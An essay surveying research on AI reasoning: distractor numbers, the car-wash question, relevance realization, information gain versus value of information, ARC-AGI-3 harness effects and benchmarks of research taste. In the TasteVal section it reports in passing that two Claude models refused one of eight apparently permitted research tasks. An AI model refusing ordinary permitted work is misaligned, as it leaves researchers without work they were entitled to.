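Suppose a shop sells 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, five of them bruised, and the question is how many it sold. The answer is 27, but a model that subtracts the bruised apples gets 22. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a 2023 test, GSM-IC, that added irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems and often led models to wrong answers. GSM-NoOp, from 2024, used clauses that sound as if they should affect the answer but don't. The models in those tests are now several generations old.

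Newer models still have the weakness. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one irrelevant number to each of a set of Bengali school problems, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models on the original problems, changed their reasoning to use it. *DAGGER* (2026), also on Bengali problems, found that the score of a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7 per cent to 13.0 per cent on one set. Reasoning models lost less, between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points, but used about five times as many tokens as the standard models. The most damaging additions were numbers about someone or something related to the subject of the question. Models may do worse here partly because they have seen less Bengali than English, and the ones in *DAGGER* were small.

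An extra clause also makes a problem longer, which could itself lower accuracy. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separated the effects of length and content by rebuilding GSM-NoOp with matched controls. Clauses of similar length without any digits made no measurable difference. Clauses that used the same number only descriptively lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and 5.2 when they wrote out their reasoning. Clauses that seemed relevant to the calculation lowered it most, by about ten points in both conditions.

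### Leaving out the fact that matters

The best-known test of this kind began as a social media post. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four, including ChatGPT and Claude, told him to walk, which failed to account for the need to get the car there. People discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem.

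*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested the joke on seven models, using three scenarios with six phrasings of each. It measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" as an immediate answer. For six of the models, "walk" was more probable on every phrasing of the car-wash question, by average factors ranging from about nine to about a million. Across all three scenarios, these six together got only 9 of 108 prompts right. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which got 16 of 18. The size of the error didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

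The experiment also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is fine. The distance to a car wash should make no difference, because the car has to be there. But the models became more inclined to drive as the distance grew, in much the same way for both destinations. Mentioning the car wash shifted their answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance. The need for the car therefore affected their answers, but only as one consideration weighed against the short walk, when it should have settled the question. Attention, which also blends many things by weight, is not enough to explain this, because GPT-OSS-120B is a transformer too.

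The experiment forced an immediate answer, so it is weak evidence about models that think first. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), let Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer freely. With a short prompt that set out a structure for its reasoning, the model answered "drive" 100 times out of 100. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts, of the kind a commercial product might use, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other. The model could evidently find the missing fact, but whether it did depended on the rest of the prompt. As late as July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave examples of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending the walk, which it attributed to the influence of an explicit number.

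This evidence covers only a few questions, and one is now so famous that future models will probably have been trained on it, so a right answer from them will be weak evidence. Still, the mistake matters for judging what to ask. The sensible reply to the car-wash question might be to ask where the car is, and a model that overlooks the car's location has no reason to ask about it.

### The claim that no computation could do it

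Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the strongest current claim that better training can't close such gaps. They use "relevance realization" to mean turning an ill-defined situation into a definite problem. They argue that every living thing, including bacteria, does this and that no algorithm can do it completely.

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and the large world that organisms live in. An algorithm needs a definite set of features, actions and goals to work with, as do the formulas for expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer would bring). In a large world, nobody can list all the features that might turn out to matter, and the relevant ones share no property that would identify them. Having an algorithm choose which features to consider creates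 a new problem with its own set of options, which something else has to choose, and so on without end. Since organisms do manage to pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't do it by computation.

Their own explanation is that organisms have goals because they have to keep themselves alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it. Its goals, the actions open to it and the opportunities around it keep changing one another, so nobody could list the possibilities beforehand. They say a machine, by contrast, has only the goals someone gave it, even if it learns without human labels.

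Rival accounts try to explain relevance by computation. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality holds that people use rough shortcuts that work well enough in familiar surroundings. On this view a system doesn't need a perfect test of relevance, since people lack one too and regularly overlook things they could have foreseen. Another account, predictive processing, holds that the brain weighs its inputs by how well it can predict them and favours actions that quickly reduce its prediction errors. Jaeger and colleagues answer that shortcuts only help once something has picked out the relevant cues, and that both theories take the agent's goals for granted.

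The regress seems to me the weakest part of their case, because it stops wherever something other than another choice provides the starting point.

Evolution shaped what organisms treat as relevant. A bacterium moves towards sugar because it descends from bacteria that did so and survived, not because it works out that sugar matters. Jaeger and colleagues allow that inherited successes and failures can shape which opportunities an organism responds to. Training does a similar job for a network. The training target comes from outside, whereas the bacterium's own survival is at stake, but this difference in whose goal it is doesn't show that one process is computable and the other isn't. A program also doesn't need a list of everything that could be relevant to respond sensibly to a new case, just as a language model doesn't need a list of all possible sentences.

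Jaeger and colleagues also concede that algorithms can partly mimic relevance realization. As with Searle's Chinese Room, a good enough imitation would be enough for reliable ability, so their argument matters for scaling only if the imitation keeps failing in unfamiliar situations. The car-wash results could be such failures, but they also fit the simpler explanation that most of the models had poor habits, since one model usually avoided the mistake and another avoided it every time with the right prompt.

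Their point about goals is harder to answer. What is relevant depends on the goal, and the man with the dirty car had already supplied one. A scientist deciding what to work on for the next ten years has no user to tell her what the work is for.

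## How the worth of a question can be calculated

An engineer with a broken machine has an easier problem than that scientist, because she knows what the work is for. If she can also list the possible faults, with the probability of each and the harm it would do, she can calculate which test to run using either of two standard formulas. One measures how much a test reduces her uncertainty, and the other measures how much it improves her decisions. The two formulas often select different tests.

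### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the result is in bits. If N possibilities are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ N. Eight equally likely faults give 3 bits of uncertainty, and three yes-or-no tests will find the fault if each one halves the number of faults remaining.

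Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used entropy to compare experiments. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

A test's worth has to be an average because the engineer must choose the test before she knows the result. Sandia Labs' *Learning from Experiments*, a tutorial on experimental design, describes the same quantity as how far, on average, the results would move someone's beliefs.

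Suppose a halving test tells the engineer whether the fault is among numbers 1 to 4 or numbers 5 to 8. Either result leaves four equally likely faults, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the test gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which is the most any yes-or-no test can gain.

A second test checks only for fault 1. It comes out positive one time in eight, which leaves no uncertainty at all. Seven times in eight it comes out negative and leaves seven faults, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. So

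EIG = 3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

By this measure the halving test is nearly twice as good.

### Value of information

Now suppose that fault 1 is dangerous. It will cost 100 unless the engineer takes a precaution that costs 20, while the other seven faults need no action. The value of information is the amount by which an answer would, on average, reduce the cost of her best decision:

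VOI = (cost of the best choice now) − Σ P(result) × (cost of the best choice after that result)

Without any test, leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of 100/8 = 12.5, and the precaution costs 20, so she does best to leave it alone. The table shows what she should do after each possible test result.

| Result | Probability | Chance of fault 1 | Expected cost of doing nothing | Best choice and its cost |
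|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving test: fault is in 1 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25 | Precaution, 20 |
| Halving test: fault is in 5 to 8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, 0 |
| Test for fault 1: positive | 1/8 | 1 | 100 | Precaution, 20 |
| Test for fault 1: negative | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, 0 |

With the halving test, her expected cost is 1/2 × 20 = 10, so the test is worth 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. With the test for fault 1, it is 1/8 × 20 = 2.5, so that test is worth 12.5 − 2.5 = 10. The test for fault 1 is worth four times as much as the halving test, although it yields only about half as much information.

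Even a test that identified the exact fault, and so gained all 3 bits, would be worth only 10, because the engineer treats the seven harmless faults alike. An answer has value in this sense only if it could change what she does, so a test for fault 2 is worth nothing, although it gains the same 0.54 bits as the test for fault 1. If it is positive, she does nothing. If it is negative, the chance of fault 1 rises to one in seven and the expected cost of ignoring it to 14.3, which is still less than 20, so she again does nothing.

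The value of a question also depends on prices, which don't affect how many bits of information the answer provides. If the precaution cost 30, the halving test would be worthless, because a one-in-four chance of losing 100 wouldn't justify spending 30.

Lindley meant his measure for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than at a decision. That is reasonable for much of science, since a physicist who measures air resistance can't foresee every use of the result. The statistician José-Miguel Bernardo showed in 1979 that information gain is a value of information in one special case, where the decision is which probabilities to report and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Pre-training uses the same penalty, with the next token as the true answer. Under this penalty, all eight faults matter equally and the halving test is worth the most, but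 engineers and doctors rarely face decisions in which every fault matters equally.

### What computation can and can't supply

Choosing among questions takes a lot of calculation, and more computing power clearly helps with that. There are 127 ways to divide eight faults into two groups, and more than 500 million ways to divide thirty. Looking several questions ahead multiplies the work again, but it is sometimes necessary. With the precaution at 30, the halving test is worthless on its own. But if the dangerous half turns out to contain the fault, the engineer can halve it again, and one time in four overall she ends up with two candidates, one of them dangerous. The precaution is then worth taking, which brings her expected cost down to 1/4 × 30 = 7.5. The two tests together are worth 5, but a program that looked only one question ahead would wrongly run neither.

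It doesn't help with the inputs to the formulas, which are the list of faults, their probabilities and the costs. If the machine has a ninth fault that nobody listed, both calculations are wrong, and no one can tell from the arithmetic. Drawing up the list is a version of the frame problem.

Pre-training could supply many of these inputs. A language model's training text includes repair manuals, medical textbooks and complaints on internet forums, so the model can list the common faults of a washing machine and put them in a plausible order. For everyday problems, that answers much of the objection that the inputs must come from somewhere else. The probabilities are less trustworthy, because people write more about rare and dramatic failures than about dull ones. How much a failure matters also depends on the situation. A stopped pump is far more serious in a dialysis machine than in a garden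 pond, and a model may have to ask which one it is dealing with. The training text also won't contain hypotheses that nobody has formed yet.

A model can also have the right knowledge and fail to use it, as happened with the car wash. We therefore need to measure whether models ask good questions in practice.

### Asking for one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains problems that a model can solve after asking exactly one question. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" The right question is how many she started with. The model chooses from a list of questions, which may include the option of asking nothing. A question either gives the model enough to solve the problem or doesn't, so there is no need to judge stakes or probabilities.

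The problems outside school maths were about logic and planning. In the logic problems, the model gets rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn". It has to work out which further fact about her would settle whether she has another trait, such as being pleasant. In the planning problems, the model is told only part of how some blocks are stacked and has to ask for the fact that would determine the shortest way to rearrange them.

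The table shows the share of correct choices the models made after seeing four worked examples. The last row is for an ordinary search program that explored the possibilities ten steps deep.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 25% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 22% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 26% | 11% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 11% | 84% |
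| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38% | 19% | 93% |
| Search program | 99.8% | 94% | 100% |

No model reached 50 per cent on logic or planning with any form of prompt, though OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview came within a tenth of a percentage point on logic when the prompt had no worked examples.

Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, gives the most direct comparison of sizes. Going from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the maths score from 38 to 67 per cent, but the logic score stayed at about 25 per cent. Without the worked examples, the smallest model got almost no logic questions right and the largest got 29 per cent right. Four examples removed nearly all of that difference, so it was probably mostly due to how well the models understood the format. Results from three small models are weak evidence about scale in general.

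The search program's near-perfect scores show that the models failed at something that needs only step-by-step calculation. A current model that can write and run its own programs might do much better. But the search program started from a version of each problem already written in symbols, with every variable and rule listed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models that can solve a problem know what to ask when part of it is missing. They put the missing fact back, had the models solve the completed problems, and then looked only at the cases each model had solved. Planning scores were somewhat higher on these cases, with Gemini's score without worked examples rising from 47 to 54 per cent. Logic scores hardly changed. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, yet picked a right question for only 27 per cent of them. The completed logic problems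 have true-or-false answers, however, so a lucky guess could count as a solution. Across all the problems, skill at solving correlated only mildly to moderately with skill at asking.

### When several facts are missing

A real request often leaves out more than one thing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended QuestBench's logic and maths problems to cases where up to four facts are missing, and added problems from genetics and medicine. It tested models including GPT-5, which was then a year old, and Gemini 3 Flash. The easier maths problems had become almost too easy to be a useful test, so models had improved on them since QuestBench.

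Models nearly always detected that something was missing. In the logic problems, they reported having everything they needed only 0.6 per cent of the time. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model named the exact set of missing facts in more than 40 per cent of the problems missing two facts or 20 per cent of those missing three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

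When the models could ask one question at a time, they often stopped too soon. A useless first question did little damage if the next one was useful, lowering scores by no more than five percentage points compared with a good start for 12 of 14 models. On the harder problems, a model's success depended more on whether it kept asking. Spreading the same number of questions over several turns also tended to work better than asking them all at once, perhaps because each answer helped the model choose the next question.

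The medical problems, which Huang and colleagues built from diagnostic guidelines, posed a further difficulty because the order of the questions mattered. For example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination makes sense next. Models that collected every necessary fact but in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often than those that followed the guideline's order.

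These results separate skill at asking from skill at answering better than most tests do. On MediQ, an earlier medical test in which models can question a patient, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60 to 70 per cent of the cases right before asking anything, so its final score is a poor measure of its questions. Huang and colleagues instead checked whether the facts a model had gathered were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. On the logic problems, models answered correctly once they had all the missing facts, so they failed because their questions hadn't obtained those facts.

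Gains in solving problems carried over to asking questions almost completely in school maths, where the missing quantity is usually easy to spot, but much less in logic, where finding what is missing means tracing a chain of rules backwards from the conclusion.

### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If each question halved the remaining candidates exactly, twenty questions could pick out one thing among 2^20, or about a million. The game suits the theory well because a researcher can score each question in bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) does this by counting the candidates that remain after each answer.

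Information gain seems to measure something useful about a question. In *GuessingGame* (2025), one language model tried to identify a hidden object by asking another model questions in its own words. A one-standard-deviation increase in information gain per question was associated with 43 per cent shorter games. When Huang and colleagues showed people pairs of questions, they preferred the one with the higher expected gain 76.5 per cent of the time.

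Models' early questions typically eliminated most of the candidates, but their later ones often failed to separate the few similar candidates that were left. Success also depended on more than the questions asked. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished set of questions and answers, the stronger ones identified the object more reliably.

The prompt affects how much of the judgement comes from the model. In *Game of Thought* (2026), one prompt lists all the candidates and instructs the model to find a question that divides them equally, to within one item. The experimenter has supplied both the hypotheses and the strategy, so the model only has to think of a property that about half the items share. Another prompt leaves out the halving rule but forbids unnatural questions, such as how many words an item's name has. Such a question can gain a full bit of information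 without using any knowledge of the items themselves.

The game also penalizes every wrong guess equally. Huang and colleagues treated all questions as equally burdensome, though they note that real ones differ in effort, delay and risk. In medicine, a blood test and a biopsy might gain the same number of bits, but the biopsy is more invasive. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes the decision-based measure as a framework for communication between people and AI agents, which is closer to what an assistant needs when deciding whether to interrupt someone with a question.

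### Discovering the goal by playing

All these tests specify what the model has to find out, but ARC-AGI-3, the newer test from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell, and gets no instructions. In the prompt, AI models are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. They have to work out by trial and error what each key does and what counts as winning.

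A key press in an unfamiliar game is a question put to the game, and the scoring charges for it. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a good human player:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. A model that beats the person gets a small bonus, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

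The foundation kept only games that people can solve. It gave each game to ten members of the public and required at least two of them to complete every level at first sight. The average player does much worse, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games under this scoring.

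The scores below come from a hidden set of games, played with the standard set-up. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, cites the figure for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same hidden games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference is the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long.

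OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work the game out again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and reduced the text it generated to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its explanation.

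With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 at the maximum, though oddly it scored 35.2 with the effort set to none. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. More test-time compute made up for some of the lost memory, but keeping the memory worked better and cost less, since an answer is worth much less to a player who forgets how they reached it.

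Which figure to use depends on the comparison. Only the Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Sol's 7.8 per cent should be compared with Astra's 62.7, not with 99.9 as in many news reports. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. But the Standard harness bears directly on judgement, because the model has to decide what will matter later and write it down. Astra at maximum effort scored 36 points lower when it had to do this.

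Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the high score to scaffolding rather than general intelligence. Scaffolding tailored to particular games can inflate a score. In the foundation's own tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. This criticism is less convincing for the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses features that OpenAI offers for ordinary work. Strands Agents claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own software, but ARC Prize hasn't verified that result.

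Astra's questions were also efficient. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. In its notes, Astra recorded each game as a set of rules in a shorthand it made up, with entries for where things were, what each control moved and which steps remained.

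This is much stronger evidence of asking good questions than the logic problems, and it comes from a far newer model. Astra was given no list of hypotheses and had to form its own about what each key did and what the goal of the game was. ARC Prize cautions that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Players also know there is a goal, because somebody designed the game, and they can tell at once when they have found it, because the next level appears.

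## How well AI models choose experiments and research problems

Researchers rarely get a sign of success as clear as reaching the next level of a game, and they have to commit time and money before they see any results. Choosing well under these conditions takes research taste, which several groups measured in AI models in 2026. Models have improved quickly at choosing experiments, and on one test the best model now outperforms human experts. Models do worse at choosing research problems, but those results are harder to trust because experts disagree about which problems are good.

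### Measuring taste by the computing time it saves

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight problems like those AI developers work on, including choosing training text, fine-tuning existing models and making models resist hostile prompts.

The eight problems are secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but one that was left out of the test has been published. The solver gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must assemble the best 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score is the trained model's loss on fresh text, averaged over the nine languages, so Zulu, with only 12 million tokens in the pool, counts as much as Mandarin, with 1.47 billion. The solver has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how to filter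 out spam and cookie notices, and which of these to test first.

In TasteVal, a Researcher makes such decisions and a Coder carries them out. The Researcher is either the model under test or a human expert, and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without knowing whether the Researcher is a person or a model. A sensible first experiment on the nine languages would give each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering, which means going through the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher can then compare every later idea with that result.

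This division keeps programming skill out of the score. Before the Coder sees each description, another model checks that it leaves the Coder no research decisions. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs as when separate copies did them, so the division doesn't seem to understate its ability much.

Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking counts only towards the 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt is the expert baseline.

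The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (expert's computing time to reach a score)/(model's computing time to reach the same score)

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the calculation compares how long the expert and the model each took to reach the lower of their two final scores. Suppose the expert used all 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is then 40/20 = 2, and by this definition the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. If the model did worse, the multiplier is below 1. OpenAI's o1 got 0.07 because the experts needed about 7 per cent of the 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match o1's score after 40. The overall figure is a geometric mean across tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average out at 1.

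| Model | Compute multiplier (expert = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, which hardly affects their figures. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level in less than half the computing time. Its whole interval lies above 1, so it probably beat the baseline, but with so few tasks the size of its lead is very uncertain. The comparison also favours the experts, because it compares a model's average over six attempts at each task with the best human attempt. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

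### Saving time and getting further

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate that would increase it sixteenfold in a year.

Final results have improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each run's final solution, regardless of how long it took, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. Models' scores on this scale have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

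The two trends are compatible because progress on a hard problem usually slows down, so a slightly better score late in the work can correspond to a large saving in time. If an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that scores 11 per cent higher at every moment reaches 1.0 after 20 hours. Its compute multiplier is 2, although its final score is only 11 per cent higher. The multiplier matters to a laboratory that wants to get through its list of experiments faster, while the final score matters to one that hopes for results its staff could never have reached.

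The cause of the speed-up is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet train models directly for experimental taste. If so, it improved as a by-product of general ability, which would support the expectation that judgement improves as error falls. But as with METR's task lengths, the trend can't show how much of the gain came from compute.

Varying the thinking time of a single model gives a cleaner comparison. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 rose as Jaffe and Sherburn raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to maximum. They also built a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum effort and cost 53 per cent more, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. It also worked differently,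 searching more of the literature, often writing down a numerical prediction before an experiment finished, and listing the conditions under which it would stop one early.

### Taste or tuning

TasteVal's tasks are unusually easy to experiment on. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little random noise, and everything fits on one chip. A Researcher can therefore make a lot of progress by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Critics can fairly call this optimisation rather than taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree, attributing the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization".

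Another model sorted 540 of the AI Researchers' chosen solutions by originality. A "tuned" solution adjusts a known recipe, a "composed" one combines known parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of a part, and an "invented" one contains a part not found in the literature. The better runs relied less on tuning and more on composing. None of the 540 solutions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

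But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. The tasks apparently don't require invention, at least within 40 hours of computing, so TasteVal can't show whether people or models would do better on problems that require it.

Real research problems also seldom come with a scoring program. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method and the practice scores for four of the tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts the models competed against had seen their own scores. Still, not knowing the target could plausibly cut a model's efficiency by about half. Both models built their own tests in almost every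 run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This probably did little harm on these tasks, where scores varied so little by chance, but the same habit in a drug trial would produce a lot of false discoveries.

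Part of experimental taste is knowing what an experiment will show, because a test with a predictable result has little expected information gain. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Their errors have shrunk steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the compute multiplier shows a sudden change of pace.

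### Choosing from their own lists

A scientist also has to come up with candidate experiments and decide which to run first. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers about language technology, with the code but no suggested direction. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that could show whether an idea deserved a larger study. It set a threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance that the result would pass it, and ranked the five. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. Other AI agents then ran all the experiments, so the rankings can be compared with the results.

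Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. AI reviewers rated only 73 of those 194 as both non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. Of all 415 experiments, about two thirds built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 per cent opened a new direction. One paper contained an argument that its faster method of generating text was correct. The four larger models produced eight lists of experiments for this paper in total, and all eight began with the same check of that argument.

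The models' rankings of their experiments added little. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But that was only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the model had written down first, with an interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the experiments roughly in the order they had written them.

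The models' predictions were better than assuming that every experiment had the average chance of passing. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, predicted about as well, so the extra reading and searching behind the proposals did not measurably improve the predictions.

The share of a model's experiments that passed was a poor measure of how well it chose them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. They also set stricter thresholds, and 25 per cent of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In one case, four attempts tested the same idea, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three attempts required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

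AI models did all the grading in this study, and no human researchers took part for comparison. The study is therefore better evidence about how models rank their own ideas than about how good those ideas are. AI companies seem cautious about relying on such rankings. Kanke cites a May 2026 METR report that found no evidence that any of four leading developers let AI agents set their research agendas.

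### Good designs and less valuable questions

The clearest attempt to separate choosing a question from designing a study comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. The adviser is Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. Doctoral students and AI models judged pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. They chose the design that would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, the study that would teach them more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

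GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, and models did little better for almost two years. They typically compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. This is weak evidence, because states that adopt a policy may differ in other ways, such as wealth, that explain the result. From January 2026, almost every new model beat Snyder's designs. These models looked for natural experiments, in which an accident or arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For instance, if a grant goes only to towns with more than 10,000 people, researchers can compare towns just above the cutoff with towns just below it.

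The questions did not improve in the same way, and graders found them much less valuable than Snyder's. This suggests that a model can learn to answer questions well without learning which questions people care about.

Both comparisons are somewhat unfair. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and economists and political scientists have become much stricter about causal designs since then, so a current researcher might also improve on the designs in those papers. The models' questions were compared with those in the most cited papers of a long career, a far higher standard than a typical project. Hall and Myers had also given the models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, which may have helped with design more than with questions.

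In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models anticipate computer science research. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and measured how closely these matched papers published in 2026. Even researchers in the same field seldom have the same idea, so the standard was how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The models reached about 26 per cent of that standard in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas.

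The models often arrived at the same problem as a human paper but approached it differently. Some large networks consist of many "experts", only a few of which work on any one token, and fetching the others from slower memory takes time. One paper retrained the part of the network that picks the experts so that it reused recent ones. A model working on the same problem left the network unchanged and added a program to predict which experts it would need next.

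Failing to match a human paper doesn't show that a model has poor taste, because its proposal might still be good. Zhong and colleagues therefore had eleven experienced reviewers score 192 papers and proposals without knowing their source. Proposals scored nearly as high as papers on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but much lower on how likely the work was to succeed (50 against 71). Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success, averaging 47, so most of them were probably not opportunities that researchers had overlooked.

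Matching human ideas was also a poor guide to quality when Zhong and colleagues compared the models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. Two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than four newer ones, and making up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap.

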